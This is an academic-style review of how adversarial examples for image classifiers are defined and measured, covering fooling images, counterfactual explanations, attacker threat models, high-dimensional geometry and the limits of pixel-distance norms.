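Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, keep the term "adversarial example" only for historical reasons. They use it to mean a mismatch between a human's decision and a network's, which need not involve an adversary.

Their formal definition is much narrower than that remark. Given an input x that the person and the network label the same way, an adversarial example is a second input, within a distance d of x, that the person still gives that label but the network does not. This is the norm-ball definition with a person setting the label. In practice, even the person's label is often assumed. In one of their cases, a tiny perturbation makes a network classify a red traffic light as green, and they replace human judgement with the assumption that two images a very small distance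 apart are the same.

Another of their cases, in which adding rain to the view from a car makes a network steer left when it should steer right, fits the remark better than the formula. Rain wouldn't make a driver turn the other way, but it changes pixels all over the picture, so the formula covers this case only if d is large.

Read literally, the remark covers any input on which people and the network disagree. This is nearly the same as what Huang and colleagues call "erroneous behaviour", which includes every ordinary test error. The table below uses this broad reading.

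| Definition | Error | Correctly handled reference | Deliberate search | Imperceptibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imperceptible change (2013) | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Norm ball | Required, judged by the clean image's label | Required in some versions | Not required | Not required, but the change must fit the budget |
| Attacker's intent (2017) | Intended, but need not happen | Not required | Required | Not required |
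| Human–machine mismatch | Required, judged by people | Not required | Not required | Not required |

### Confident labels for static

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, produced images that don't fit neatly under any of these definitions. They used an evolutionary algorithm that started with pictures made of random pixel values, altered some values at random and ran the result through a network. If the network gave any class more confidence than it had given that class's best picture so far, the new picture replaced it.

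They tried this first on a digit classifier that misclassified only 0.94 percent of the MNIST test set. In fewer than 50 generations, every run produced images that the network classified as each of the ten digits with at least 99.99 percent confidence. To a person, the images looked like television static. AlexNet was harder to fool, with a median confidence of only 21.59 percent across the 1,000 ImageNet classes after 20,000 generations. Even so, it labelled some static with at least 99 percent confidence for 45 of those classes.

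A second version evolved formulas that compute each pixel's colour from its position, which tends to give symmetrical, repeating patterns. After 5,000 generations, AlexNet's median confidence in these images was 88.11 percent, similar to its confidence in natural photographs. The patterns often contained some features of the class, though a person who did not know the label would not have guessed it. The one for "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, and the one for "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water.

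Nguyen and colleagues call these "fooling images" and contrast them with perturbed photographs, which lie just across a class boundary from a natural image. A fooling image can be far from every natural image and deep inside the region the network assigns to a class. This is possible because a classifier divides the whole space of possible images among its classes, while the training images occupy only a tiny part of that space.

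The network's mistake here is its high confidence. None of the 1,000 labels is correct for static, but the softmax has to divide 100 percent among them, so some label must come first. Nguyen and colleagues retrained the network with an extra class for fooling images, which gave it a correct label to choose. On ImageNet this reduced the median confidence of newly bred patterns from 88.1 to 11.7 percent, but on MNIST it did not help, even after 15 rounds of breeding and retraining.

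The attacker's-intent definition also gives inconsistent results for these images. Nguyen and colleagues write that they did not set out to fool anything and had hoped the pictures would be recognisable. Strictly, their first fooling images were therefore not adversarial examples, but the ones they later bred to test the retrained networks were, even though they used the same procedure to make both.

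### Six cases

The next table applies the four definitions to six inputs. The network misclassifies all of them except the repainted cat, a photograph of a cat edited until everybody sees a dog. The network also labels it a dog. The image spam is an advertisement turned into a picture so that a filter cannot read its words.

| Input | Imperceptible change | Norm ball | Attacker's intent | Human–machine mismatch |
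|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural test error | No | No, if the reference must be correct | No, unless someone picks it out to fool the model | Yes |
| Image spoiled by random noise | No | Only if the noise fits the budget | No, unless someone added the noise to fool the model | Yes, if people can still read it |
| Apple in a mesh bag | No | No | Yes | Yes, if "material" is a mistake |
| Static with a confident label | No | No | Depends on why someone made it | Unclear, since people have no label for it |
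| Cat repainted as a dog | No | No at usual budgets, yes at very large ones | Only if someone meant to fool the model, and then the attempt failed | No |
| Image spam | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The 2013 definition excludes all six. Spam is the most surprising exclusion, because the study of such inputs began with attacks on spam filters. Gilmer and colleagues reprint a real example of image spam and point out that the spammer composed the whole picture from scratch. Without an original message, a perturbation can't be measured.

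The mismatch definition has the opposite fault. It covers almost every mistake, so "adversarial" means little more than "wrong". Only the attacker's-intent definition clearly separates the spam from the natural test error, which is a good reason to prefer it in security. For experiments on a fixed set of images, the norm-ball definition is still the easiest to apply, because a computer can check it without information about anyone's intentions.

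The noise case depends heavily on the amount of noise. If the noise makes a digit unreadable, as the strongest noise in the 2013 experiments nearly did, it is doubtful that the digit still has a correct label, so a classifier's answer may not count as a mistake.

### Whose judgement sets the correct label?

The norm-ball formula gives the wrong result for the repainted cat if the budget is large enough to allow the edit. The network correctly answers "dog", but the formula counts this as an error because it compares the answer with the clean image's label, "cat", instead of with what the altered picture shows.

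A perturbation meant to fool a viewer can accidentally change what the picture shows. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) perturbed pictures to see whether people who glimpsed them would make the same mistakes as networks. They asked whether they had fooled people or just changed what the pictures showed. An appendix includes a cat that already looked a little like a dog. After they perturbed it towards "dog", the resemblance was plain even on a long look, and a perturbation of only eight grey levels was enough to make it more dog-like. They left this picture out of the experiment. For the others, they relied on people with unlimited time generally still seeing the original animal.

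Elsayed and colleagues argue that comparing a network's answer with what people say an altered image shows can be a useful test for adversarial examples, but cannot define them. If an adversarial example were an input on which a model departs from human judgement, nobody could make one for a human, because human judgement would be right by definition. Their experiment would have had only one possible result. Requiring the change to be imperceptible causes the same problem, since a change that makes someone see a dog instead of a cat has altered what that person perceives. The researchers also point out that some questions, such as whether a number is prime, have answers that do not depend on opinion.

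This argument works against quick, individual judgements, but it does not rule out the considered judgement of people with unlimited time, which is the standard Elsayed and colleagues use. They acknowledge that this standard would fail in an experiment meant to fool people with no time limit, and that such an experiment would need a better source of correct labels than human viewers.

Photographs do have such a source, at least in principle, because there was something in front of the camera. If someone dyes a living cat so skilfully that every viewer says "dog", the right answer is still "cat", and a network that labels it a dog is as wrong as the viewers. Editing the image file removes this check. Elsayed and colleagues note that a perturbed image probably no longer corresponds to any real scene, and that its true class is philosophically difficult to determine. They assume that a small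 enough change does not change the class. So in most experiments on perturbed images, the "absolute standard" that Goodfellow asks for is a convention that the clean image's label carries over.

### The same search can produce an explanation

Suppose a bank's software rejects a loan application and the applicant asks why. A counterfactual explanation answers by describing the smallest change that would have reversed the decision. In the example given by Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, the bank would have granted the loan if the applicant had earned €5,000 more a year and had one fewer loan outstanding. To find such a change, a computer solves

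minimise d(x, x′) + λ · d′(f(x′), y*)

Here x is the original application, x′ the altered one and y* the desired answer. The distance d measures how much the application has changed, d′ measures how far the model's output is from y*, and λ sets the balance between them. Szegedy and colleagues used L-BFGS to minimise c·|r| + L(x + r, l). This is the same problem, since dividing by c gives the form above with λ = 1/c.

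Wachter and colleagues, who introduced counterfactual explanations to machine learning in 2017, called an adversarial example "a counterfactual by a different name". They still distinguished the two because they thought that work on adversarial examples used unsuitable distance measures, which spread tiny changes over many values, and that perturbed images were not "possible worlds", meaning things that could really occur.

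Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, reject both points. Other researchers had fooled networks by changing a single pixel, which is as concentrated as a change to an image can be, and the change still explained nothing. Perturbed images also still fool networks after someone prints them and photographs the prints, so they can occur in the real world. Browne and Swift conclude that the two are formally equivalent and differ only in what the numbers stand for. A customer can understand "Your income was £15,000 too low" but not a list of brightness changes.

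Freiesleben replies with a thought experiment about a digit classifier that is never wrong. Given a picture of a 3, the search might still return a 9 that looks much like it, which is a valid counterfactual. But the new picture really is a 9, so the classifier has not been fooled. A perfect classifier therefore has counterfactuals but no adversarial examples, so the two cannot be the same thing. On this view, an adversarial example must be misclassified, while a counterfactual need not be.

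Freiesleben's argument is sound, and it also applies to the original 2013 search. The formula specifies the closest image that the network labels l, without requiring that l be wrong. The results were mistakes because of the networks and images involved. Freiesleben explains that training images cover very little of the space of possible pictures, and those of different classes lie far apart. The network is therefore likely to be unreliable on the nearest input with another label. A loan form, by contrast, has only a few entries, each with a plain meaning, and a slightly changed form often describes another realistic applicant whom the model judges correctly.

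A smaller difference is how close the input must be to the original. A counterfactual has to be the closest input that changes the answer, because a needlessly distant one can mislead. Suppose a higher salary alone would have secured the loan, but the explanation changes both the applicant's salary and gender. The applicant would wrongly conclude that gender had mattered. An attacker doesn't need the closest input, and inputs further past the decision boundary tend to transfer better between models.

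Freiesleben therefore calls x′ adversarial to x if x′ lies within ε of x, the model gives x′ a different label from x, and that label is wrong for x′. The last condition excludes the repainted cat, because "dog" is now the correct label. The definition also excludes static, because Freiesleben allows only inputs that have a true label. The model need not classify x correctly.

This definition requires every altered input to have a true label, and for some tasks there may not be one. Browne and Swift observe that a network reading a digit can be right or wrong, but that for a system deciding on loans or bail there is "no independent ground truth outside the algorithmic decision". In Freiesleben's own example of an adversarial loan application, the applicant claims to have two more pets than she really has, and gets the loan. If Browne and Swift are right about loans, that application has no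 true label, so it does not meet Freiesleben's definition.

The missing standard might be the bank's written policy, or whether the applicant eventually repays. Freiesleben instead suggests calling a change adversarial if it alters the decision through features that have no causal bearing on the right answer. A change in pets would qualify, unlike a change in salary. However, Freiesleben does not formalize this definition and doubts that causal models suit individual pixels, which are what most adversarial examples change.

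### What may the attacker submit?

For security work, Gilmer and colleagues distinguish five situations by what the attacker is free to do, rather than seeking a single definition of closeness.

- Indistinguishable perturbation: the attacker receives a randomly drawn input and may change it only in ways that a person cannot detect. They prefer "indistinguishable" to "imperceptible" because it stresses the comparison with the starting point.
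- Content-preserving perturbation: the attacker again receives the input but may change it visibly, provided the content survives. A picture of a particular person must still clearly show that person.
- Non-suspicious input: the attacker may submit anything that looks real to a human observer.
- Content-constrained input: the attacker may submit anything that carries the required content, such as a picture of a cat, though not of one particular cat. For malware the requirement is that the program still does its job, and human perception may not come into it.
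- Unconstrained input: the attacker may submit anything at all.

An illegal broadcast of a pay-per-view boxing match is an example of content preservation. The pirate has to get the video past software that recognises copyrighted material, and the audience has to be able to follow the fight. Viewers want the pirate to succeed, so they will put up with cropping, a wide border or footage filmed off a television screen. For non-suspicious inputs, Gilmer and colleagues imagine a group of people who are banned from a building. Cameras compare every face with a list, and guards watch for odd behaviour but do not know the banned faces. The guards will accept any disguise that looks like an ordinary uncovered face. Measuring how far the disguise departs from the wearer's real face makes little sense, because the guards never see that face. Spam is an example of a content-constrained input. A thief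 trying to get past the face recognition on a stolen phone has no constraint on the input, because nobody else is watching. Gilmer and colleagues could not find a convincing real case that required an indistinguishable change.

Only some of the five can be ordered from strict to loose. Every indistinguishable change preserves content, but a change that preserves content can still look suspicious, as a film of a television screen does, and a disguise can look innocent without preserving any content. The norm-ball rules do not fit neatly into any of the five, though Gilmer and colleagues place them closest to the indistinguishable case.

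Whether a defence works can depend on which changes the attacker is allowed to make. Gilmer and colleagues took the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to withstand changes of up to 0.3 to every pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Nobody had broken it under those rules. They then allowed any change to background pixels more than two steps away from the digit's bright strokes, and the network's accuracy fell to zero. Drawing a single straight line across the image at a random angle also worked well. This required no knowledge of the network's parameters, and it took a median of six attempts to cause a mistake. These changes are so large in every norm that a ball big enough to contain them would also contain pictures of other digits.

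## Are adversarial examples a separate kind of error from ordinary mistakes?

Measurements on image classifiers mostly support the view that adversarial examples are the same mistakes networks make on grainy or badly compressed pictures, and that a search finds the nearest ones. Szegedy and colleagues suspected instead that adversarial examples fill tiny pockets, which would make them a separate kind of error, perhaps with its own cause. The measurements tie adversarial examples to mistakes on noisy images in particular, and the error rate on clean test images predicts much less about them.

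### From noise to the nearest error

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, start with a classifier whose boundary between right and wrong labels is flat, as it is for a linear model. Let d be the distance from a correctly labelled image to that boundary, and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value in the image. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the image across, and that part follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, however many values the image has. The share of noisy copies that end up on the wrong side is therefore

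μ = Φ(−d/σ)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. Solving for the distance gives

d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

So for a flat boundary, the error rate in noise fixes the distance to the nearest error.

Suppose σ is 0.1, or about 25 grey levels, and the classifier mislabels 1 percent of the noisy copies. Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, so the nearest error is 0.23 away. For an ImageNet picture with 150,528 values, typical noise of this strength has a length of 0.1 × √150,528, or about 39. The nearest error is therefore about 167 times closer than a typical noisy copy. A change of length 0.23 could shift about 3,500 of the values by one grey level each. In three dimensions, the same noise would have a typical length of 0.17, and a 1 percent error rate would not imply any surprisingly close mistakes.

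Reducing the error rate in noise increases the distance to the nearest error only slowly. At one error in a million, that distance is still just 0.48. Ford and colleagues calculate that even with very strong noise, σ = 0.6, the error rate would have to be below 10⁻¹⁵ to put the nearest error more than 5 away. They also print ImageNet pictures with changes of up to that size, and the changes are almost impossible to see.

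### How well do real networks fit?

The boundary of a neural network is not flat, so Ford and colleagues tested whether the formula still held. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network mislabelled 1 percent of noisy copies, then used projected gradient descent to look for the nearest error. They tested CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, some with ordinary training and others with noisy or adversarial training. For most images, the distance to the nearest error they found was close to the formula's prediction. The adversarially trained network differed most from the prediction, and its errors were further away than predicted.

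The formula can be less accurate for individual pictures. When noise with σ = 0.08 was added to copies of a panda picture, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1 percent of them "miniature poodle". From that rate, the formula predicts that the nearest poodle error is at a distance of 0.246, and a targeted search found one at 0.189. But an untargeted search found an error only 0.024 away, where the network labelled the picture "indri", a kind of lemur. If the boundary at that distance were flat, the network would label about 38 percent of the noisy copies "indri", but the paper gives only the poodle rate.

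The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality limits how far the noisy copies can typically be from an error, whatever the shape of the boundary. If a classifier mislabels a share μ of the copies (less than half), the median distance from a copy to the nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ). A flat boundary reaches this limit exactly, and five networks came close to it. This is evidence against the pockets, because errors scattered in tiny pockets would typically be much nearer to the noisy images than a single block with the same error rate. It isn't proof, since gradient descent could miss very small pockets.

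Maps of two-dimensional slices through the space of images give a similar impression. In several of them, an error found with random noise and one found by the search lie in the same connected region. In one slice, an ordinary test image that the network wrongly labels "elephant" shares a region with an adversarial image given the same wrong label. In other slices, the two errors lie in regions belonging to different classes.

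The effects of adversarial training are further evidence that adversarial examples are related to ordinary mistakes. It raised a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under one common type of noise from 59.3 to 82.8 percent, even though the network had not been trained on that noise. Several published defences that only hid the gradient from attackers did not improve performance under Gaussian noise. However, the link does not hold for every kind of image damage. On pictures with severely reduced contrast, adversarial training lowered accuracy from 85.7 to 55.3 percent.

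The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which a random straight line could fool, is an exception. In Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3, it labels 78.2 percent of digits correctly, compared with 96.9 percent for an ordinarily trained network. It seems to have learned to round each pixel to black or white, which removes small changes but doesn't help it recognise damaged digits. A network can therefore become more robust to adversarial changes within a set budget while becoming less robust to ordinary damage.

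Tiny changes that nobody searched for can also cause mistakes. Ford and colleagues found that an ImageNet network correctly labelled 57 percent of pictures with strong noise, but only 10 percent after ordinary JPEG compression, which altered the noisy pictures in ways that are hard to see. In one case, the network recognised a space shuttle with 99 percent confidence before compression and labelled it a submarine afterwards.

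### Two spheres

Nobody can write down the full set of possible photographs or the correct label for each. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) therefore invented a task where both are known, in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (also known as *Adversarial Spheres*). Each input is a point in 500-dimensional space that lies on one of two spheres with the same centre, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3. The classifier has to tell which sphere the point is on.

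They trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it made no mistakes on another 20 million. They then used a gradient search to look for errors, keeping every point on its own sphere so that its correct label could not change. The search found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

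These errors are on the spheres themselves, so they are not strange inputs of a sort that the task could never produce. Gilmer and colleagues proved that they have to be close. If a classifier mislabels a share μ of the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

where n is the number of dimensions. With 500 dimensions and a 1 percent error rate, this is about 0.10. Doubling it requires an error rate below two in a million. Three types of network stayed near this limit throughout the part of training in which they still made enough errors to count.

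A simpler network helps to explain how a classifier can be almost perfect and still have errors near every point. It squares each of a point's 500 coordinates, multiplies each square by a coefficient, and classifies the point as on the outer sphere if the total is above 1. It classifies every point correctly only if all the coefficients are between 0.59 and 1. If one coefficient is 1.2, the network misclassifies a point on the inner sphere that lies exactly along that axis, because the total there is 1.2. At a typical point, though, that coordinate's square is only about 1/500, and the other 499 terms outweigh it. After training on a million points, one such network had 325 coefficients outside the correct range and an estimated error rate of about 10⁻²⁰.

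With unlimited training data, the same network learned all 500 coefficients correctly and had no adversarial examples. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another method. Two random points on the inner sphere are almost always about 1.41 apart, while points on the outer sphere are farther apart. Linking every pair closer than a threshold just above 1.41 therefore connects the inner points and leaves the outer ones isolated. The resulting classifier makes almost no errors, even under attack.

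Gilmer and colleagues conclude that, on this task, there is "nothing 'special' about adversarial examples as a class". Most misclassified points are close to a correctly classified one, so no feature of an input could show that somebody had tampered with it.

They did not find the same limit for handwritten digits. On MNIST, they constructed a hypothetical set of errors that contains 1 percent of the digits but lies an average of 6.59 from a typical digit. An actual network had a lower error rate, 0.7 percent, but its errors were at an average distance of only 1.3. Its error rate on clean digits does not force its errors to be that close, so they could be moved farther away without lowering that rate.

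### Theorems that small changes must exist

Other theorems apply even to a classifier that makes no mistakes. They rely on concentration of measure, the tendency of points in many dimensions to gather near the boundary of any large region. Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin give a short example in *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability*. A classifier labels random points on a sphere of radius 1 "north" or "south" by the sign of their first coordinate. The squares of a point's n coordinates add up to 1, so each square is 1/n on average. Therefore, at most a fraction 1/√n of the points are further than 1/n^¼ from the equatorial plane. With 150,528 dimensions, at least 99.7 percent of the points are within 0.051 of that plane, and a small push can change their label.

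The main results make different assumptions. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, treat images as points in a cube, with every value between 0 and 1. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assume that a smooth function turns a list of random numbers into an image. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* makes assumptions about the network rather than the images.

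| Result | Assumed about the inputs | Assumed about the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Gilmer and colleagues | Spread evenly over two spheres | Makes some errors |
| Shafahi and colleagues | Each class spread through the cube, without extremely dense regions | Gives the class at most half of the cube |
| Fawzi and colleagues | Made by a smooth function from many random numbers | Gives no label to more than half of the images |
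| *Most Convolutional Networks* | Any fixed input with values between −1 and 1 | Random, untrained weights; fixed depth; smooth units; layers that do not widen much |

In the cube, let U be the highest density that a class reaches anywhere, where 1 means perfectly even spread. For a random image from the class, the probability that the classifier either mislabels it already or changes its label within an L2 distance of ε is at least

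1 − U · e^(−πε²) / (2πε)

Shafahi and colleagues print 2π in the exponent, but their derivation gives π. If U and ε are both 1, the probability is at least 99.3 percent. That ε is small compared with the cube's diagonal, which is 388 for images of ImageNet size.

The result depends heavily on the assumption about U. If a class fills a smaller cube in which each value covers only half its range, U is 2 to the power 150,528, and the formula guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 182, nearly half the diagonal. Real pictures are much more restricted than this, because neighbouring pixels tend to be alike. Shafahi and colleagues recognise this and call the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable "ill-posed", because the answer depends on the data, the attacker and the measure of distance.

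They also show that more pixels alone don't make classifiers easier to fool. If every pixel of an MNIST digit becomes a 2 × 2 block of identical pixels, the image and the perturbation needed to defeat every possible classifier both double in length. In their experiments, CIFAR-10 networks were far easier to fool than networks trained on enlarged digits with about the same number of values. They attribute this at least partly to the greater variety of the photographs.

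The theorem of Fawzi and colleagues concerns images made by a function from random inputs, and its limit on robustness depends on how much that function can stretch distances. If it stretches them by at most a factor L, more than 80 percent of images are within a distance of 2L of an image with another label, while the length of a typical image grows with the square root of the number of random inputs. For CIFAR-10, they estimate that a change of 10 percent of an image's length can alter any classifier's answer on at least a quarter of images. In their tests, the change needed was about 0.02 percent of an image's length for ordinary networks and 0.2 percent for an adversarially trained one. The theorem therefore allows classifiers 50 times as robust as the best one they tested, and it cannot explain why networks fall so far short of the limit.

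The 2026 result on convolutional networks does predict very small changes to the input. With at least 95 percent probability, a single gradient step changes the answer, and for most inputs the step is about 1/√d of the input's length, where d is the number of input values. The proof shows that the output is small, the gradient is not, and the gradient stays nearly constant over the step. But the network is untrained, so its answers are arbitrary. The result shows how sensitive such networks are before training, but it doesn't establish whether the changed answers are a special kind of mistake.

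### Why people might escape the theorems

The theorems for "any classifier" would also apply to a person sorting pictures. Fawzi and colleagues point this out and conclude that if people really need large changes before they see a different object, natural images cannot come from a very smooth function with a great many random inputs. For example, images could instead come from a separate function for each class, which could leave gaps between cats and dogs that no small change can cross.

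*A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) makes a related objection. Concentration means that most points in a large region lie near its boundary, but this doesn't explain why small changes affect natural images if those images all lie near the middle.

The equator example and the theorems about the cube and the smooth function count any change of label, including a correct one. A point pushed from north to south across the equator really is in the south, so a perfect classifier is right to change its answer. Freiesleben's definition requires the new label to be wrong, so it would not count such a point as an adversarial example. The theorem about the two spheres counts only real errors, so a perfect classifier would have no adversarial examples in that theorem's sense.

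Researchers can estimate whether real images are concentrated enough. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues developed a general method for doing this from samples in *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019). Prescott, Zhang and Evans improved on it in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021). They found that concentration would still allow an imperfect CIFAR-10 classifier a robust accuracy above 93 percent at a budget of 8/255. The most robust published model in Bunzel's survey reached 75.28 percent. The estimate does not show how to train a more robust model, but it makes concentration unlikely to be the main cause of the failures.

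Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, compared the same pictures at several resolutions. As the resolution rose, each class took up an exponentially smaller share of the space, which undermines the theorems' assumption, yet the networks became easier to fool. More input values therefore seem to make attacks easier, but the theorems do not explain why. The paper leaves open how much of the effect is due to the images and how much to the networks.

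### Targets, confidence and repetition

One reason to treat adversarial examples as a separate kind of error is that an attacker can choose the mistake. A network might ordinarily confuse two breeds of dog, but Bastounis and colleagues made a network label the same picture of a peacock as a scorpion, a Rottweiler and a toaster, with changes too small to see.

The flat-boundary formula suggests that this control does not require a special kind of error. Suppose that, in noise with σ = 0.1, the model classifies one in a billion copies of the peacock as a toaster. No realistic amount of random testing would find that mistake, but according to the formula it is only 0.60 away, about 2.6 times as far as an error that affects 1 percent of the copies. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues likewise found that causing a chosen label required only a little more distortion than causing any error, and that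 the difference shrank as resolution increased.

A model's high confidence in its wrong answer is also weak evidence that adversarial examples are a separate kind of error. In one of the CIFAR-10 examples that Ford and colleagues examined, the nearest error was 0.12 from the clean image and had a confidence of 61.4 percent. Moving another 0.07 in the same direction raised the confidence to 99 percent. The confidence depended on how far past the boundary the search went.

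The remaining difference between adversarial examples and ordinary mistakes is how the inputs are chosen. Ordinary testing assumes that inputs arrive independently of each other, but the attacker Goodfellow describes breaks that assumption by repeatedly submitting one mistake. Suppose a classifier mislabels 0.5 percent of natural images. Someone trying them at random will need about 200 attempts, on average, to find a mistake. If they then keep submitting that image, the classifier will be wrong every time, even though nobody has perturbed the image and the test error is still 0.5 percent.

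Reducing a classifier's error rate to one in a million would make an attacker's first search for a misclassified picture much longer, but the attacker only has to find one. The defender can then train the classifier on that picture. Goodfellow expects the defender usually to win if the attacker has to commit to an attack first, but an attacker who can test the retrained classifier can look for another mistake. He therefore recommends choosing between classifiers based on what share of inputs is likely to come from attackers. In his ImageNet example, a more robust network with lower accuracy on clean images is the better choice only if attacks make up more than about 7.1 percent of its inputs.

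## Does distance between pixels measure closeness in meaning?

Tests of robust accuracy give every image within ε of a clean image the same label as the clean image. Goodfellow calls this propagating labels and says it is the purpose of using norms, because having people label every image that a search produces would be slow and expensive. He would rather test classifiers on every possible image, if there were a way to label them all.

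A test that allows only small pixel changes works only if distance between pixels tracks what the images show. Two images can be far apart in pixels and still show the same thing, so the test misses changes that an attacker could use. Images that are close can also show different things, and the test then marks a model wrong for correctly giving them different labels.

### Fours, nines and noise

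Goodfellow measured distances between MNIST digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1. For each norm, he looked for the closest two digits from different classes, leaving out the 1s because many look like 7s. For comparison, he took a 4 and added random noise of up to 0.3 to every pixel. In the table below, L1 is the sum of the absolute changes to all the pixels.

| Pair of images | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
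|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 7 (closest in L0) | 63 | 35.0 | 4.86 | 1.0 |
| 7 and 9 (closest in L1) | 91 | 19.9 | 3.21 | 0.996 |
| 4 and 9 (closest in L2) | 110 | 21.7 | 2.83 | 1.0 |
| Another 4 and 9 (closest in L∞) | 121 | 34.0 | 3.82 | 0.76 |
| 4 and the same 4 with noise | 784 | 116.0 | 4.8 | 0.3 |

The noisy 4 is still a 4, but its L2 distance from the clean one is 4.8, while a real 4 and a real 9 are only 2.83 apart. An L2 limit loose enough to allow the noise therefore also allows a change of digit. The noise produces a large distance because it changes every pixel. Changes spread evenly between −0.3 and 0.3 have a typical size of 0.3/√3, or about 0.17, so across 784 pixels they give an L2 distance of about 0.17 × √784 = 4.8. The 4 and the 9 are closer because the pen stroke that separates them covers far fewer pixels, even though it changes those pixels completely.

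L0 and L1 also place the noisy 4 further from the original 4 than some other digit. L∞ ranks the two correctly, with a distance of 0.3 for the noise and at least 0.76 for a change of digit, because it prevents the perturbation from concentrating in a few pixels, where it could add or erase ink. Goodfellow recommends L∞ mainly for recognising objects in pictures.

However, the table covers only digits in MNIST. A picture halfway between the 4 and the 9 in the fourth row is within 0.38 of both. If the budget were 0.4, a classifier robust on both digits would have to label that picture as both a 4 and a 9, which is impossible. The label has to change somewhere between the two digits, but we can't tell where from the norm.

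### The same content at a large distance

Shifting a digit by one pixel can produce a large distance between the two images, even though people would read the digit the same way. For example, a 1 might be drawn as a white vertical stroke on a black background, 2 pixels wide and 20 high. Moving it one pixel to the right turns 20 pixels black and another 20 white. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the L2 distance is √40, or about 6.3, which is more than twice the distance between Goodfellow's 4 and 9. The L∞ distance is 1, the largest possible.

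The same is true of photographs. *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) reports how far two CIFAR-10 pictures were from their originals after other researchers had shifted and rotated them slightly. A network mistook the altered dog for a cat and the altered horse for a truck. In each case at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values had changed, and the distance was at least 0.87 in L∞ and 15.83 in L2. The usual L2 limit for perturbing these images is 0.5. Defences designed for perturbations whose norm is limited do not stop such attacks.

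The slightly rotated dog is at an L2 distance of 16 from its original, but a change of that size can also make a picture unrecognisable. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) added random noise of the same size to CIFAR-10 pictures, and the five people in a pilot study recognised about 5 percent of them.

In *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, Hosseini and Poovendran (2018) created adversarial examples by changing the colours of pictures. They described each pixel by its hue (the position on the colour wheel), its saturation (how vivid the colour is) and its value (the largest of the red, green and blue numbers). They shifted every pixel's hue by the same random amount and every pixel's saturation by another, and left the value unchanged to preserve the shapes. Without using gradients, they tried up to 1,000 random shifts per picture, starting with small changes in saturation,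 and stopped at the classifier's first mistake. Half a turn of the colour wheel makes a pure red pixel cyan, which changes all three of its numbers by their full range, so the usual limits on pixel changes would rule it out.

The recolouring attack cut the accuracy of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network from 93.6 to 5.7 percent. The network of Mądry and colleagues, trained to withstand small L∞ perturbations, did little better, falling from 87.3 to 8.4 percent. A single random change of hue fooled the ordinary network on more than 14 percent of the images. Training on recoloured pictures raised accuracy under the attack to 69.1 percent but lowered accuracy on clean images by about four points.

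Hosseini and Poovendran assumed that recolouring preserves the class because of shape bias, the finding that people name new objects by their shape more than by their colour or size. The assumption is reasonable for the ten CIFAR-10 classes, since a purple truck is still a truck. It could fail when the labels depend on colour, because the same shift of hue could turn a red traffic light green.

Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, propose a definition that researchers can test on people. Most people must give the altered image the same label as the original, and people must rate it as looking hardly more modified than ordinary images from the same source. In their study of 346 people, six attacks that were not limited by a pixel norm failed the second requirement. Three changed colours and three used image generators. The pictures may still have kept their original class,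 because people can notice that a truck has been recoloured and still call it a truck.

### Different content at a small distance

Sharif and colleagues also tested whether a short distance between images guarantees that people see the same thing in them. They recruited 399 people and asked each to label 25 images, choosing from ten classes. For each norm, one group saw unaltered images and another saw images perturbed to fool a network. A third group saw images at a similar distance from the originals, but altered to fool people as well.

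For L0, a member of the team edited 75 MNIST digits by hand, changing on average about 35 of the 784 pixels, or 4.5 percent. For L2 and L∞, the team ran a gradient search on CIFAR-10 pictures and guided it with SSIM, a measure of how similar two images look. They kept SSIM high for pictures meant to fool only the network and low for those meant to fool people too. The table gives the average share of correct labels.

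| Norm and images | Size of change | Unaltered | Made to fool the network | Made to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, MNIST | 4–5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2, CIFAR-10 | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The L2 comparison is the cleanest, because both sets of altered pictures were exactly 6 away from their originals. To get starting points for the search, Sharif and colleagues used an algorithm by Zhou Wang, Alan Bovik and two co-authors, who introduced SSIM in 2004. The algorithm raises or lowers SSIM while holding the L2 distance fixed. Two pictures at the same L2 distance from the original can therefore differ greatly in how well people recognise them.

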